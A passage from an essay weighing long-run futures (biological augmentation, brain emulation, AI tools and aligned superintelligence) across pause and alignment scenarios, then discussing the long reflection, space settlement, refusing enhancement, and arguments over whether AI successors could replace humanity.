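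Biological augmentation ranks above emulation for the long-run future. Its effects would appear over a generation, so people could notice problems and stop, whereas a successful emulation could produce thousands of copies as soon as enough computers were available. Emulation research would also create partial emulations that AI developers could use, as *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns. Carlsmith suggests using a narrow "scientist AI" to develop emulation sooner, but that would also produce the partial emulations sooner.

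The length of the pause could change this order. Fifteen years is too short for strongly enhanced children to be born and grow up, so people would probably have only tools and slightly better embryo screening by the end. Forty years might be enough. The order also depends on enhanced people having better judgement and not using the pause to find easier ways of building AGI.

### If aligned AI comes first

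A safe superintelligence could make gene editing safe, work out the brain's learning rules and offer both augmentation and emulation to anyone who wanted them, so people would no longer have to choose between the routes. Aligned superintelligence would therefore rank first in this scenario, provided that the people who control it let others choose. If a dictator controlled it, most people would have been better off with tools and their old institutions.

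The ranking of the remaining options depends on whether emulations are conscious. If they are, emulation allows far more good lives than biology does. Otherwise, biological augmentation is clearly better.

| Scenario | First | Next | Last | What would change the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI continues unchecked | Aligned superintelligence | AI tools, then emulation | Augmented biological humans | AI progress stalls for decades, giving biology time |
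| A pause lasts for decades | AI tools | Augmented biological humans, then emulation | Superintelligence, until people can make it safe | The pause ends early, or emulation research becomes secure |
| Aligned AI comes first | Aligned superintelligence | Emulation, then biological augmentation | AI tools only | Emulations aren't conscious, or a few people control the AI |

### Who does the reflecting

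Some philosophers want humanity to use a safe period to work out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other stars. EA Forum's *Long reflection* lists proposed lengths for this period ranging from centuries to a million years. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) cites a research agenda in which people do this thinking "perhaps with the aid of improved cognitive ability". Such reflection would give enhanced people a purpose even after AI had taken over all practical work.

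Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that a society could sustain a long reflection for 10,000 years without harm, and suspects that moral philosophy needs contact with ordinary life. The first objection is very strong, because a society would have a 50 per cent chance of lasting that long only if its risk of collapse stayed below about 0.007 per cent a year. *For A Deep Reflection* agrees that people can't freeze progress for a thousand years, but expects AI to do the intellectual work much faster.

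Stefan Torges of Forethought disagrees with part of this in *How long is the long reflection?* (2026). He thinks AI can speed up learning but can't do people's "becoming" for them, his word for changing what they value. Suppose an AI simulated him and reported that, after enough thought, he would care above all about making a particular crystal. He still wouldn't care about the crystal, because he wouldn't have gone through the experiences that changed the simulated version's mind.

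An emulated person could go through those experiences faster, so that at five times human speed, fifty years of growing wiser would take ten. But Torges regards the people who come out of such a simulation as somebody else, so following their conclusions would be like letting a friend make all his decisions. Emulations could therefore tell everyone else where a line of thought leads, but biological people would still have to decide whether to follow it.

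### Settling space

In a comment on the EA Forum, Kao suggests that people could reflect on the way to other stars, since the journeys might take thousands of years or far longer. This would suit emulations, who don't need food and could pause themselves for most of the trip. But the settlers would already have decided to leave and might have claimed their destination. Kao doesn't see this as a big obstacle, but people who stayed behind might, especially if they had no say in who left first.

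The first space settlers may come from very few countries. In a November 2026 podcast, Forethought discussed why SpaceX could give the United States about 99 per cent of world launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the country could then exclude its rivals. Countries that wanted a share would have to agree on rules before that happened. Emulation makes such rules more urgent, because a small spacecraft could carry a whole population as stored data.

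### Staying as one is

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what people would do in a "solved world", where machines do everything better than humans. Even unpaid effort might lose its practical purpose. A drug could replace exercise, for instance, and a robot might be better at raising a child. Enhancement wouldn't make people useful again, because the machines would still be better. People would have to want enhancement for other reasons, such as a longer life, deeper understanding or experiences that an ordinary brain can't have.

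Bostrom thinks life in such a world could still be good. It could contain pleasure, rich experiences, activities worth doing for their own sake, invented goals like those in games, and ties to other people and traditions. Someone who refused every enhancement could have all of these to some degree. Ties to other people may be a reason to refuse enhancement, if friends and family want the person they already know.

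Refusing enhancement is a real choice only if people can support themselves without it. The economist Gregory Clark notes that Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 but fewer than two million by 1924, because engines had made many of them not worth feeding. Unenhanced people would need what horses lacked, which is property and political rights that their more capable neighbours continued to respect.

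The choice is more complicated for children because their parents make it. Children whose genes were edited can't later choose to have been born without the edits. If their parents left their genes alone, they could still choose enhancement as adults, provided safe treatments for adults existed. Once aligned AI had made adult enhancement safe, parents would have much less reason to enhance embryos, except to prevent serious disease.

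### Whether humans need heirs

Some thinkers would accept a future without human or human-derived minds. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis has argued that one planet hardly matters among hundreds of billions of stars, and that more intelligent machines would be an improvement on humanity. The philosopher Eric Dietrich points to human cruelty and racism, and argues that human extinction wouldn't matter if machines kept only our good side. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed them rather than resist it.

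Critics reply that a highly intelligent civilisation could still lack value, like the joyless one Bostrom feared competition would produce. Yudkowsky argues that leaving out even one human value could ruin the result. For example, an AI that cared about happiness but not novelty might fill a solar system with minds endlessly repeating one perfect experience. Dietrich's condition that machines keep only our good side is also very close to the alignment problem, so his argument doesn't support building AI before anyone has solved that problem.

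Even so, critics haven't shown that successors must descend from humans. Emulations that had competed and edited themselves for centuries might have less in common with us than an AI that valued friendship and curiosity. Torges expects even our future selves to seem extremely alien after thousands of years of reflection. Whether the successors are conscious and live well matters more. The experts Caviola and Saad surveyed thought consciousness more likely to be possible in brain simulations than in machine learning systems, which gives emulations a modest advantage.

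People now alive also have a claim to go on living, whether or not their successors would be better. Killing someone to make room for a happier person is still murder, and the same is true if the replacement is a superior machine civilisation. De Garis's point about the size of the universe also weakens his own case, because if there are hundreds of billions of stars, AI successors could leave the Sun to humanity and give up almost nothing.
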